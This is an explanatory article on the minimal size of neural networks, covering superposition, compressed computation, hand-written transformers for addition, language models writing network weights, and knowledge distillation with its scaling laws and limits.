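The weight-decay experiments show that how much a network packs features together depends on how it was trained, as well as on its data and width. James Butterworth goes further in a post on the discussion site LessWrong, arguing that superposition may be the default even in a network with plenty of room, because solutions that mix features together vastly outnumber those that keep them apart. If so, polysemantic neurons would not show that a network has run out of room.

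Two perpendicular feature directions in a layer of two neurons can be rotated to any angle, but each feature has its own neuron at only four of those angles. At all the others, both neurons respond to both features. Training is unlikely to land on one of the four angles unless it favours them.

The directions need not be perpendicular either, as long as the network can learn separate weights for reading the features. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), an overlap of 0.6. Reading the first with weights (1, −0.75) and the second with (0, 1.25) recovers both exactly. Almost any two directions in a plane allow this, though only a tiny fraction of pairs are perpendicular. The overlap causes no errors and does not show whether the layer is full.

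This supports Butterworth's conclusion about polysemantic neurons, but it does not show that a network with spare room will represent more features than it has dimensions. A reader objected that the post treated polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, and Butterworth agreed. The number of solutions also does not determine which one training reaches. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the same weights store and read each feature, so overlaps do cause errors, and removing the overlaps can lower the loss. Butterworth demonstrated the idea in a small example and hypothesized that it extends to large networks.

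*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and others, 2024), which studies features that share a neuron by accident, provides firmer evidence. It uses a relative of the toy model with at least as many neurons as features, and adds a penalty that pushes each feature onto a single neuron. A feature usually ends up on the neuron it was most strongly connected to at the start. With m neurons, two given features have a 1 in m chance of starting with their strongest connection to the same neuron. In half of those cases their weights have opposite signs, so the ReLU at the output can separate them and training doesn't push either one off the neuron. For n features, this predicts about n²/4m shared neurons. With 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons, and still four in a network with 4,096.

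Two features that share a neuron with opposite signs have opposite directions, and the network can recover both. They therefore meet the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues use, even though most of the layer is empty. But in these experiments only one feature was present at a time, so sharing a neuron caused no errors. If the features sometimes occurred together, sharing would cause errors that training could reduce by separating the features.

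To show that a layer is full, researchers would have to recover more features from it than it has dimensions. Even then, the network might not need all of those features for its task.

### Compressed computation

The networks described so far only store features and read them back. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Handling each input separately takes two neurons per input, but when the inputs were sparse, the trained network shared neurons among them. Sometimes a neuron produced a positive signal at the wrong output. Another neuron then pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

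A later attempt to find computation in superposition turned out to be misleading. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A residual connection carries x past the neurons and adds it to the output, so the neurons only compute the ReLUs. The obvious solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and omits the ReLUs for the other 50. When one of those other inputs is present, its squared error averages 1/6, because the missing ReLU is 0 for negative values and x for positive ones, where x² averages 1/3. Averaged over all 100 inputs, the error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

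The trained network did better than this and spread each input's computation over several neurons. It seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they suspected it depended less on sparsity than superposition should, though their experiments on this were inconclusive.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The original network wrote its 100 inputs into a 1,000-dimensional space using fixed random directions that were only nearly perpendicular, so a little of every input leaked through the residual connection into the other outputs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that training the neurons in this network is equivalent to training them alone to produce ReLU(x) + Mx. The matrix M describes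 the correction for the leaks, which was an unintended second task for the neurons.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied M. Without it, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. Making M larger lowered the loss up to a point, and the neurons mostly worked along the 50 directions in which M had the strongest effect. They also built weights by hand from M alone. These weights also beat the obvious solution but did not match the trained network, so part of the mechanism is still unexplained.

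Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both papers, then helped find a version that does appear to compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either get one input right and another wrong by 1, or get both wrong by 0.75. The first option has the lower total squared error (1 against 1.13), but the second has the lower total fourth-power error (0.63 against 1). Raising the power therefore favours solutions that handle every input moderately well.

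Their network learned only 50 of the 100 functions with squared error, but it learned all of them about equally well with the fourth power of the error. The other powers they tried between 2.5 and 8 had the same effect. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. Shi and colleagues report that the outputs averaged about 81% of their proper size, which also reduces the interference they cause elsewhere.

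Linda, who was training networks to hold more small circuits than they had neurons, argues in a LessWrong post that squared error generally does not push toy models towards superposition. That claim is too broad for networks that only store features, since sharing has the lower squared error in the two-feature case. For computation, the results of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim are consistent with the post's claim. Language models train on a different loss, so these experiments do not settle how much they compute in superposition.

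A short program could also generate a close substitute for the fourth-power network's weights, even though the network has no neurons to spare for its 100 functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced its 10,000 weights with a list of which neurons each input uses and three numbers: the weight for those neurons, the weight for all other neurons, and a scale for an output layer calculated from the first two. The resulting loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with 28 times for the obvious solution. A list they designed themselves, with five neurons per input and as little overlap as possible, did equally well.

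## Networks written by hand

People can set a network's weights by hand to learn how small a network for a task can be, without depending on what training happens to find. They have written tiny networks this way for tasks such as addition, where they already knew a short procedure, but have done much worse at tasks such as reading handwriting, where nobody knows a short procedure.

### A copy of the curve detectors

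One way to test an explanation of a trained network is to rebuild part of the network from it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) did this for ten neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a different angle. In the trained network, the first layers respond to edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and slight curves, and the last step combines those into full curves. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from neurons that respond to smaller shapes along the outline of its own shape.

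In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a short Python program that filled in the weights of a new network on this plan, without copying the originals. The program set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. It could be short because the neurons come in families. The ten curve detectors do the same thing at different angles, so one rule, rotated, covers all of them, and most of the line and edge detectors in the layers below follow the same pattern.

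The hand-written neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and angles. But the originals also recognise curves regardless of colour and texture, and the copy did not reproduce this. Some of the small, unexplained weights in the original may provide this ability.

Curves are also among the most orderly things an image model detects. In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers. He added that no one fully understood any non-trivial network. In 2026 researchers re-examined how many of InceptionV1's neurons people can interpret.

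### Compiling programs into weights

Most later work on hand-written networks concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between tokens by giving each token a weighted average of values from the others. A layer of neurons then works on each token separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the token's list, so the list serves as a shared memory.

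*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language in which every operation corresponds to one of the transformer's two kinds of layer.

One of their examples computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text x, a, c, x, a layer of neurons first marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention layer then averages these marks over all the positions so far, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

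Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and lists every value each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the text length are fixed. Tracr then turns each operation into a ready-made block of attention or neurons, assigns the blocks to layers so that each runs after the blocks it depends on, and writes out the weight matrices.

Each variable gets its own dimensions, at right angles to all the others, so the compiled network has no superposition. This makes the network easy to read but wider than it needs to be: the example uses 14 dimensions, 12 of them for the input. Lindner and colleagues therefore compressed compiled networks into fewer dimensions by training one projection and leaving all the other weights fixed. The compressed networks dropped features that the program did not need (the example program does not need to distinguish "a" from "c")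 and put less important ones into superposition, as the toy model of Elhage and colleagues had.

By 2026 developers were compiling much larger programs. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists projects that put a processor and a file system into versions of Qwen3.5, a family of open language models. LM2 itself puts a trained network into a language model. Its developers train the inner network so that the language model's number format can represent the network's calculations exactly, then add those calculations to the language model as extra layers. They don't need to know what procedure the inner network has learned, because they copy its calculations directly instead of translating them from a program.

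*Program-as-Weights* (2026) deals with tasks too fuzzy for ordinary code. Someone describes the task in words, and a trained compiler turns the description into a small set of extra weights for a language model that otherwise stays fixed. The description can be short because the language model already has most of the skill, so the method does not show that the whole skill can be described briefly.

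### Adding two numbers

In early 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos set up a contest, AdderBoard, to find the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers. An entry has to get at least 99% of 10,000 test sums right. It has to produce the answer one digit at a time, with each digit fed back in as input for the next, and the surrounding code may not do any of the adding.

The sum 58 + 67 = 125 shows what the network has to do. Many entries put the lowest digit first, so the input is 8 5 + 7 6 and the answer is 5 2 1. In simplified form (entries differ in the details), the work has three steps:

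1. **Aligning the digits.** To write the tens digit, the network has to find the 5 and the 6. Every digit comes with a code for its position, and the two tens digits have the same code. Attention gives nearly all its weight to tokens whose code matches, so it returns the average of 5 and 6, which is half their sum.
2. **Adding each pair.** If a column's total t is 10 or more, the network has to subtract 10. For whole numbers, two neurons can detect this, because ReLU(t − 9) − ReLU(t − 10) is 1 when t is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. The units add up to 15, so the neurons give 6 − 5 = 1, and the digit is 15 − 10 = 5.
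3. **Passing the carry.** The tens column also needs the 1 carried from the units. The network can work it out from the digits already written, because 8 + 7 − 5 = 10. Adding a column's two digits and subtracting the digit written below them always gives 9 or 10 if there was a carry, and 0 or −1 if there was not. The tens therefore total 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, and the network writes 2. For the hundreds, 5 + 6 − 2 = 9 signals another carry, and the network writes 1.

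A 36-parameter entry, described in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, avoids carrying by using attention to weight each digit by its power of ten, so that a single activation holds the whole sum. The network writes the highest digit first and subtracts the value of each digit it writes. If the sum is 125, it compares 1.25 with 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, and writes 1 because 1.5 is closest. That leaves 25, so it compares 2.5 with the same values and writes 2. The last digit, 5, is exactly halfway between 4.5 and 5.5, so the network needs an extra adjustment to choose 5.5 and write 5.

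By mid-April 2026, the smallest hand-written entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, and both got every test sum right. The coding agent Claude Code produced the first trained entry, which had 6,080 parameters. Outside the contest's table, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reported a trained network with 57 parameters and perfect accuracy, and the code collection *TinyAdder* includes a hand-written network with nine parameters.

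### What the parameter count leaves out

These totals are so low partly because AdderBoard counts a weight once even if the network uses it in several places, and does not count fixed position codes.

Zarechnev's network, for example, has 57 parameters, but writing out every copy and every fixed code would take about 160 numbers. It represents each of the ten digits by two numbers, which would normally take 20 parameters. But the ten points are evenly spaced along an arc of a circle, so three parameters (the radius, the starting angle and the step) generate them. The network also uses one grid of ten weights for three different purposes, and its position codes are fixed, so they don't count as parameters.

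The hand-written entries depend even more on the rules. The 36-parameter network has 95 parameters by its author's count if every non-zero number is included. The author thinks a few design changes and looser rules could reduce the total to about 12, and concedes that the nine-parameter version stretches the rules. According to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, a rival contest is stricter in that it also counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, although weights that share storage still count once.

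The parameter count also doesn't reflect how precise each number has to be. The 36-parameter network holds a sum of up to 11 digits in one activation. A 32-bit floating-point number has only about seven digits of precision, so the network needs 64-bit numbers.

Information left out of a network's parameters often has to be built into its design. Zarechnev started with a trained network of 242 parameters, inspected its weights, built any regularities into the next version and trained again. At one stage, the points for the digits lay on an ellipse whose axes had a ratio of 1.005. Making it a circle saved a parameter, but the code now had to specify the circle. A fair measure of an adder's description length would therefore include the code. The whole description is still short, so addition remains a clear case of a skill that fits in a very small network.

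### Why training needs more

A person writing weights can set them directly to a solution, whereas training starts from random weights and has to reach one through many small adjustments, each guided by the current errors. Some small networks are hard to find this way. The person who built the 36-parameter network doubts that training could find it, because its very large outputs would make training unstable and almost nobody trains with 64-bit numbers.

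Training also needs examples of the hard cases. A column passes on an incoming carry only if its two digits add up to exactly 9, which happens in one random column in ten. Only one carry in 100,000 travels through the next five columns, so random training sums rarely include one. Zarechnev made 80% of the early examples heavy in carries, then phased those examples out on a fixed schedule. All three training runs of a 74-parameter network succeeded. Only about one run in ten had succeeded for a 75-parameter network trained with fewer carries and a different schedule.

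Zarechnev estimates that having to learn the solution multiplies the number of parameters needed by 1.43, comparing the 57-parameter trained network with a hand-written one of 40. Compared with the 10-parameter entry, the factor is 5.7. Both factors depend on the counting rules and on how hard people have tried, so neither is a stable measure. Several contestants had seen accuracy collapse in trained networks below about 800 parameters, an apparent limit on training that better designs and training methods later lowered by more than a factor of ten.

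Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it might miss the simplest network. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) used a training objective that adds the number of bits needed to describe the weights to the number needed to correct the network's predictions. They built a simple transformer for an algorithmic task by hand, and the objective favoured it. But standard methods, starting from random weights, did not find such a simple solution when training on the same objective. The failure lay in the search, since the hand-built network showed that the design could represent a simple solution that the objective rewarded.

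A trained network's size is therefore only an upper limit on the size its task requires. That leaves room for compression, but we can't infer from it how to find a smaller network, or whether one exists for a task less regular than addition.

### When there is no program to compile

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small game-playing networks in a single reply, without running code. Its network for a simplified version of the video game Breakout had 20,486 weights and scored 517. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training by trial and error.

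Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They caution that the trained network was probably a weak baseline, because others have reported scores of about 679 with a well-tuned version of the same training method, though perhaps under different conditions.

They also examined the original Breakout network, which has only 815 nonzero weights. Two neurons register the ball's direction, four compute where it will come down, and the next layer steers the paddle to that spot. The network ignores the bricks. Astra had in effect compiled a short program. Goworek and colleagues had two language models translate one of Astra's Breakout networks back into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

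Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a short program. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. A trained network of the same design reached 96.7%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%. Astra's networks detected strokes and loops and matched them against several imagined versions of each digit. They recognised most 0s and 1s but few 9s.

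The comparison is not entirely fair, because Astra saw none of the 60,000 training images. Its score therefore reflects both how well it could recall what handwriting looks like and how well it could turn that knowledge into weights. Still, the knowledge that mattered most came from data, and a few general rules about strokes were a poor substitute for it.

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) let each language model test and rewrite the network it had written over 30 to 50 rounds, still without training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication, every run with Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. The smallest networks with 100% accuracy on the examples used during the search had a median of 166 parameters.

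One of these networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, A and B, by repeatedly replacing them with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. Starting from 18 and 12, this gives 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6, and finally 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Each step needs only three ReLU neurons. Two compute |A − B|, as in the absolute-value network, and the third can carry A forward. Subtracting ReLU(A − B) from A then gives the smaller number. The network repeats this block 1,000 times, exactly the number of steps needed for 999 and 1.

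The networks for language tasks had about 190,000 parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the median network for algorithmic tasks, and were less accurate. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive contains 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses positive evidence after a word such as "not". For deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the networks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

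Mehta and colleagues also tested whether 200 words were enough to describe each network. They gave each description to a fresh session of Opus 5.5, which rebuilt the network from it. The rebuilt algorithmic networks were still perfect, and the rebuilt language networks lost only about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. But 200 words can't contain 1,515 word patterns. Opus 5.5 could supply new ones from its own knowledge of English, so the full description of a language network includes whatever part of that knowledge it used.

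### Could a language model have a short description?

Someone could write the 36-parameter network for addition by hand, but "not the one for writing poetry". Nobody has a procedure for writing poetry that could be compiled into weights. Either such a procedure exists and people have not found it, or the skill consists of so many separate pieces that any description of it would be long.

The history of these small networks gives some reason to think a shorter description might be found. The size of the smallest known network depends heavily on who looks for it. On the 13 algorithmic tasks, the median was 166 parameters for Claude Opus 5.5, but 41,600 for Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Haiku 5.5, two smaller models from the same company. Someone who had only Haiku's networks might have concluded that these tasks need about 100,000 parameters. Similarly, the 50,000 weights of the curve detectors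 would look complicated to anyone who hadn't noticed that they repeat one pattern at different angles.

The description might also be short if the memorisation account is right, because the general skill could be a modest procedure that nobody has extracted yet. Training might not find it, since even the tidy tasks have solutions that training misses.

The successes, however, all started from a known solution. People understood addition long before they wrote transformers for it, and the language models in Mehta and colleagues' experiments combined familiar methods rather than inventing new ones. When the models had no algorithm, they wrote long lists of patterns, most of them only occasionally useful, as the many-features account would predict.

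Hand-written networks also do worse than trained ones at computing features that build up over many layers. Mehta and colleagues had agents write a program that computes features of photographs, then used those features to predict brain activity in people looking at the photographs. In early visual areas, the hand-written features predicted activity as well as features from AlexNet, a trained image classifier. In later areas, which respond to more complex things such as faces, the hand-written features reached a correlation of 0.317, compared with 0.391 for AlexNet. Mehta and colleagues regard writing deep hierarchies of features without training as an unsolved problem.

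These failures could be due to the authors' limits as much as to the tasks. But the networks for the two kinds of task also developed differently once they worked. In the median run, the algorithmic network shrank by a factor of 29 after first reaching full accuracy. The language networks stopped improving about three quarters of the way through their runs and stayed near 190,000 parameters. Because each run had at most 50 rounds, this is only modest evidence that knowledge of a language takes a long description. It also doesn't show how much of a language model's reasoning resembles addition.

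## Distillation: training a small model to imitate a large one

Distillation doesn't require anyone to know how the large model works, so it can compress skills that nobody can describe as a procedure, such as writing ordinary English. The small model usually performs worse than the large one. It may be too small to do better, or its training may have been too short or used the wrong examples, and these causes are hard to tell apart.

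### What the student learns from

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary training looks only at the token that did come next. If the model gave that token probability q, the loss is −ln q, in units called nats. Distillation instead compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's for every token:

loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

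Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose the student has to predict the last word of "She poured herself a cup of tea", and only four words are possible. The last two columns of the table show how strongly each kind of training pushes the student's score for a word up or down. The push is the target probability minus the student's current probability. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for "tea" and 0 for the other words.

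| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from ordinary training | Push from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| coffee | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| soup | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| gravel | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

Ordinary training treats "coffee" and "gravel" as equally wrong, while distillation raises the probability of "coffee" and lowers that of "gravel". With enough text, ordinary training would reach similar probabilities, because "coffee" follows those words in many other sentences. The teacher's probabilities average over such sentences, so a single example gives the student that average.

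Many versions of distillation soften the teacher's probabilities with a setting called the temperature. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which turns the teacher's column into 0.41, 0.36, 0.17 and 0.06. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that language models learned best at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

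Busbridge and colleagues would have needed 129 kilobytes per token of text, or 260 petabytes for their whole dataset, to store the teacher's probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of about 32,000. Keeping only the 128 largest probabilities at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats. Giving ordinary next-token prediction 30% of the weight in the training loss brought the student back to within 0.01 nats of its loss with full probabilities.

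A cheaper method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to pass on reasoning. It doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, which companies often don't release and which are hard to compare with the student's when the two models split text into different tokens.

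### Predicting the student's loss

Busbridge and colleagues wanted to predict how good a student would be before training it. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text. In some experiments they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and training data, and in others they did the reverse. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so two teachers with the same loss produced equally good students.

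They fitted a formula to 697 training runs. With the fitted numbers filled in, a student with N parameters that trains on D tokens from a teacher with loss L_T reaches a loss of

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−2.55) × (1 + (L_T / 1.315L₀)^11.1)^(−47) × (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764

where L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D tokens:

L₀ = 1.22 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

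A student with unlimited size and data would match the teacher, so the formula starts with the teacher's loss and adds a shortfall. The last factor reduces the shortfall as the student's size and data grow. The factor with the exponent −47 is close to 1 if the teacher is much better than the student could become alone, and falls towards zero for weaker teachers, which are easy to match. The factor L_T^(−2.55) increases the shortfall for better teachers.

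For a student with a billion parameters and a teacher with a loss of 2.0, the formulas give these results:

| Training tokens | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.28 |
| 1 trillion | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 10 trillion | 2.10 | 2.11 |

The formulas are accurate to about 1%, so only the first row shows a meaningful difference. Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in general. Distillation does better when data or computing power is limited, and ordinary training eventually catches up, though later for larger students. If someone must also train the teacher and will use it for only one student, ordinary training is the better use of computing power.

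Ordinary training can catch up because distillation changes what the student learns from, but not which functions its parameters can express. Distillation therefore helps a small model approach its limit sooner without moving the limit. (A particular small model may still never get there by ordinary training, if nobody has enough data or time.)

The formula covers only how well a student predicts web text. The models scored close to chance on tests of school mathematics and general knowledge, so the experiments couldn't measure how much reasoning the students had learned. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to hold when a student trains on text written by the teacher, but they did not test this.

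### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Improving the teacher lowers the first term of the formula and raises the shortfall, and eventually the shortfall grows faster than the first term falls. For the billion-parameter student with 20 billion tokens, a teacher with a loss of 2.5 gives a student loss of 2.50, and a teacher at 2.2 gives 2.32. A teacher at 1.7 gives 2.25, but at 1.4 the student's loss rises to 2.35. The last two figures are extrapolations, because no teacher in the experiments had a loss as low as 1.7. However, Busbridge and colleagues observed the reversal directly in small students, whose predictions moved further from the teacher's as the teacher improved.

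Their explanation can be worked through by hand. Suppose the right answer is a sum of eight components, each with a weight of 1, and the squares of a model's weights may add up to at most 2. A teacher that can use only the first two components gives each a weight of 1. It misses the other six, so its squared error is 6. A teacher that can use all eight does best by giving each a weight of 0.5, for an error of 8 × 0.25 = 2. A student that can use only the first two components has an error of 6 if it copies the first teacher. If it copies the better teacher, it learns weights of 0.5 instead of 1, and its error rises to 6.5.

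The example works only if the teacher's budget stays fixed as the teacher learns more components. A larger network normally has a larger budget, so this may not be the main cause in language models. Busbridge and colleagues nevertheless believe the principle carries over.

The best choice of training examples can also depend on the student's size and how long it trains. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) had two large models write answers to 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they put the answer to which the student assigned the highest probability in a "familiar" set and the one with the lowest in an "unfamiliar" set. They then trained students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each set. After one pass through the data, familiar answers gave better results on nearly every test. After five passes, the smallest student still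 did far better with familiar answers, scoring 57.6% on the MATH benchmark compared with 44.4% with unfamiliar ones, but the largest student did better with unfamiliar answers on nine of ten tests.

The students differed in more than size, since they came from different model families and one was specialized in mathematics. The best comparison is between the students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both from the Qwen3 family. Unfamiliar answers were better for the smaller one on three of ten tests. The largest student's gains were often small, such as 93.0% against 92.0% on MATH, and each score is the best of 20 versions saved during training.

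Dang and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler model, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the student would have to change its three weights by 2, 3 and 1 to match the teacher. If it can change only the first two weights, and the training examples vary only in the first and third inputs, it will change the first weight by 2 and learn nothing else. A student with limited capacity learns only from variation in the inputs whose weights it can change.

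This fits the experiments but does not fully explain them. A student can assign a low probability to an answer because its style is unfamiliar, even if the student could represent everything in it. The five-pass results also depend on the length of training, whereas the theorem describes where training ends up.

### A proposed minimum width

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that superposition sets a hard limit on narrow students. Let α be the fraction of inputs on which a feature is absent. They claim that a student of width d can keep at most d·g(α) of the teacher's features, where

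g(α) = 1 / ((1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α)))

If each feature is present 1% of the time, g is 21.7 features per dimension, so 100 dimensions could hold about 2,170 features. In theory, the student keeps the most important features and drops the rest. Its loss then can't fall below a floor, which is found by multiplying each dropped feature's importance by its average squared value and adding up the results. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, predicted and actual floors had a correlation of 0.93.

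Sarkar and Deka then applied the formula to Pythia-410M, an open language model with a width of 1,024. To count its features, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's activations using a few entries from a long list. In a middle layer they found 28,665 features, with an average of 218 active at a time. The average feature was therefore absent 99.24% of the time, which makes g about 26.9. Dividing 28,665 by 26.9 gives a critical width of 1,065, below which a student must lose some features. At width 128, a student would keep 3,446 features and lose 88%.

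They distilled the model into five students with the same number of layers and different widths:

| Width | Parameters | Predicted floor | Observed loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The observed loss here measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's, so a perfect copy would score zero. The predicted floors are in different units, but Sarkar and Deka found that multiplying them by 8.97 and adding 0.62 gave results close to all five observed values.

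Sarkar and Deka also tested whether the student kept broad concepts. For each of six concepts, such as French, computer code and legal text, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from a model's activations. At width 128, the classifiers were about as accurate on the student as on the teacher. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.9% for French and from 96.5% to 94.1% for sports, the largest drop. They conclude that the narrow student had lost thousands of fine details, each of which matters little, but kept the broad concepts.

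### Problems with the minimum width

The formula for g fails when features are common. At α = 0, where every feature is always present, the printed formula divides by zero because ln(1/1) is zero, yet Sarkar and Deka list its value as 1, or one feature per dimension. The formula never gives less than 2.7 features per dimension. For features present 90% of the time it gives 10.5, although features in the toy model stop sharing dimensions when they are that common. For rare features, as in Pythia, the formula gives sensible values.

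The critical width also depends on how Sarkar and Deka counted features. Their sparse autoencoder had 32,768 entries, so it could find at most that many features. In the three layers they examined, 87% to 95% of the entries were in use, and a larger autoencoder might well have found more features. If F is the number of features and k is the average number active, the formula for the critical width simplifies to k ln(F/k), which is 218 × ln(28,665/218) ≈ 1,065. Doubling F would raise this to about 1,220 if k stayed the same, and to 2,130 if k doubled too.

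The value of k is also uncertain, because it depends on how strongly the autoencoder's training penalises active entries. For one layer, Sarkar and Deka give about 7,400 active entries in their description of the training but 235 in their table of results. If k is 7,400, the critical width would be around 10,600, ten times the model's width.

With the unknown constant set to 1, k ln(F/k) is also the number of dimensions that a searching decoder needs. Garg and colleagues proved that the weighted sums in a real network can need many more, so a real student might keep fewer features than the formula allows.

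The most serious problem is the student of width 1,024, which has the same design as its teacher. Copying the teacher's weights would give it a loss of exactly zero. The formula predicts almost no loss for it, but the observed loss was 0.586. The architecture can't be the cause, because it allows a perfect copy, yet Sarkar and Deka treat this as a fixed loss that the architecture imposes.

Undertraining is a likelier cause. Each student trained for 30,000 steps, with 32 passages of 512 tokens per step, or about 490 million tokens. That is 27 tokens per parameter for the narrowest student but only 1.2 for the widest, and a common rule of thumb is 20. Another 10,000 steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by only 2.8%, which Sarkar and Deka take as a sign that training was nearly complete. They don't report this figure for the widest student, which had the most left to learn. Longer training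 could therefore change the shape of the curve that the formula is meant to explain.

The close fit also adds little support, because it adjusts two numbers to match only five points. Sarkar and Deka fit the same five losses with 11.6/d^0.47 + 0.13, a curve that ignores features and has three adjustable numbers, and it matches slightly better. In this second fit, the loss that no extra width can remove is 0.13 instead of about 0.6.

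Narrower students did worse, in the order the theory predicts. Almost any theory would predict that order, though, because the narrower students also had fewer parameters. To separate the effect of width from that of parameter count, someone would have to train students with different widths but the same number of parameters until they stopped improving, then compare them.

The idea that rare details disappear before broad concepts is plausible, and the toy model drops its least important features first. But Sarkar and Deka did not check which individual features the students had lost. Their six concepts are also easy to detect, since a classifier could recognise French or code from the words alone. Sarkar and Deka also did not try the same classifiers on an untrained network.

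### Small models that learn from worked solutions

Since early 2025, most work on distilling reasoning has trained small models on solutions written by a larger one. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with first showing how well this works. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote long solutions to problems, and ordinary training on that text made several small models much better at reasoning.

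Very small students can learn to imitate a teacher's reasoning style without acquiring its skill. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on correct solutions to a few thousand mathematics problems. They varied the teacher by blending the weights of a model that reasons at length with those of one that answers briefly. Students of teachers that reasoned at length wrote long answers full of hesitation words such as "wait". But in 41 of 54 combinations of student and teacher, the student scored lower on mathematics than it had before distillation. Many long answers reached the length limit before they were finished. Deleting a small set of directions from the weights that training had added removed most of the hesitation words, but did not raise scores above the original level.

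Larger students do learn the skill, but they sometimes get worse at others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics solutions from one with 32 billion. Its average score on mathematics tests rose from 27.7 to 49.8, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 42.6 to 55.9. But its average on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, fell from 45.7 to 21.1.

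Imitating another model's text damaged abilities that the student was large enough to keep alongside its skill at mathematics. Huan and colleagues trained another copy of the student on the same problems with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training favours those with the right answer. This copy scored 53.8 on mathematics and 53.2 on the tasks that need little reasoning.

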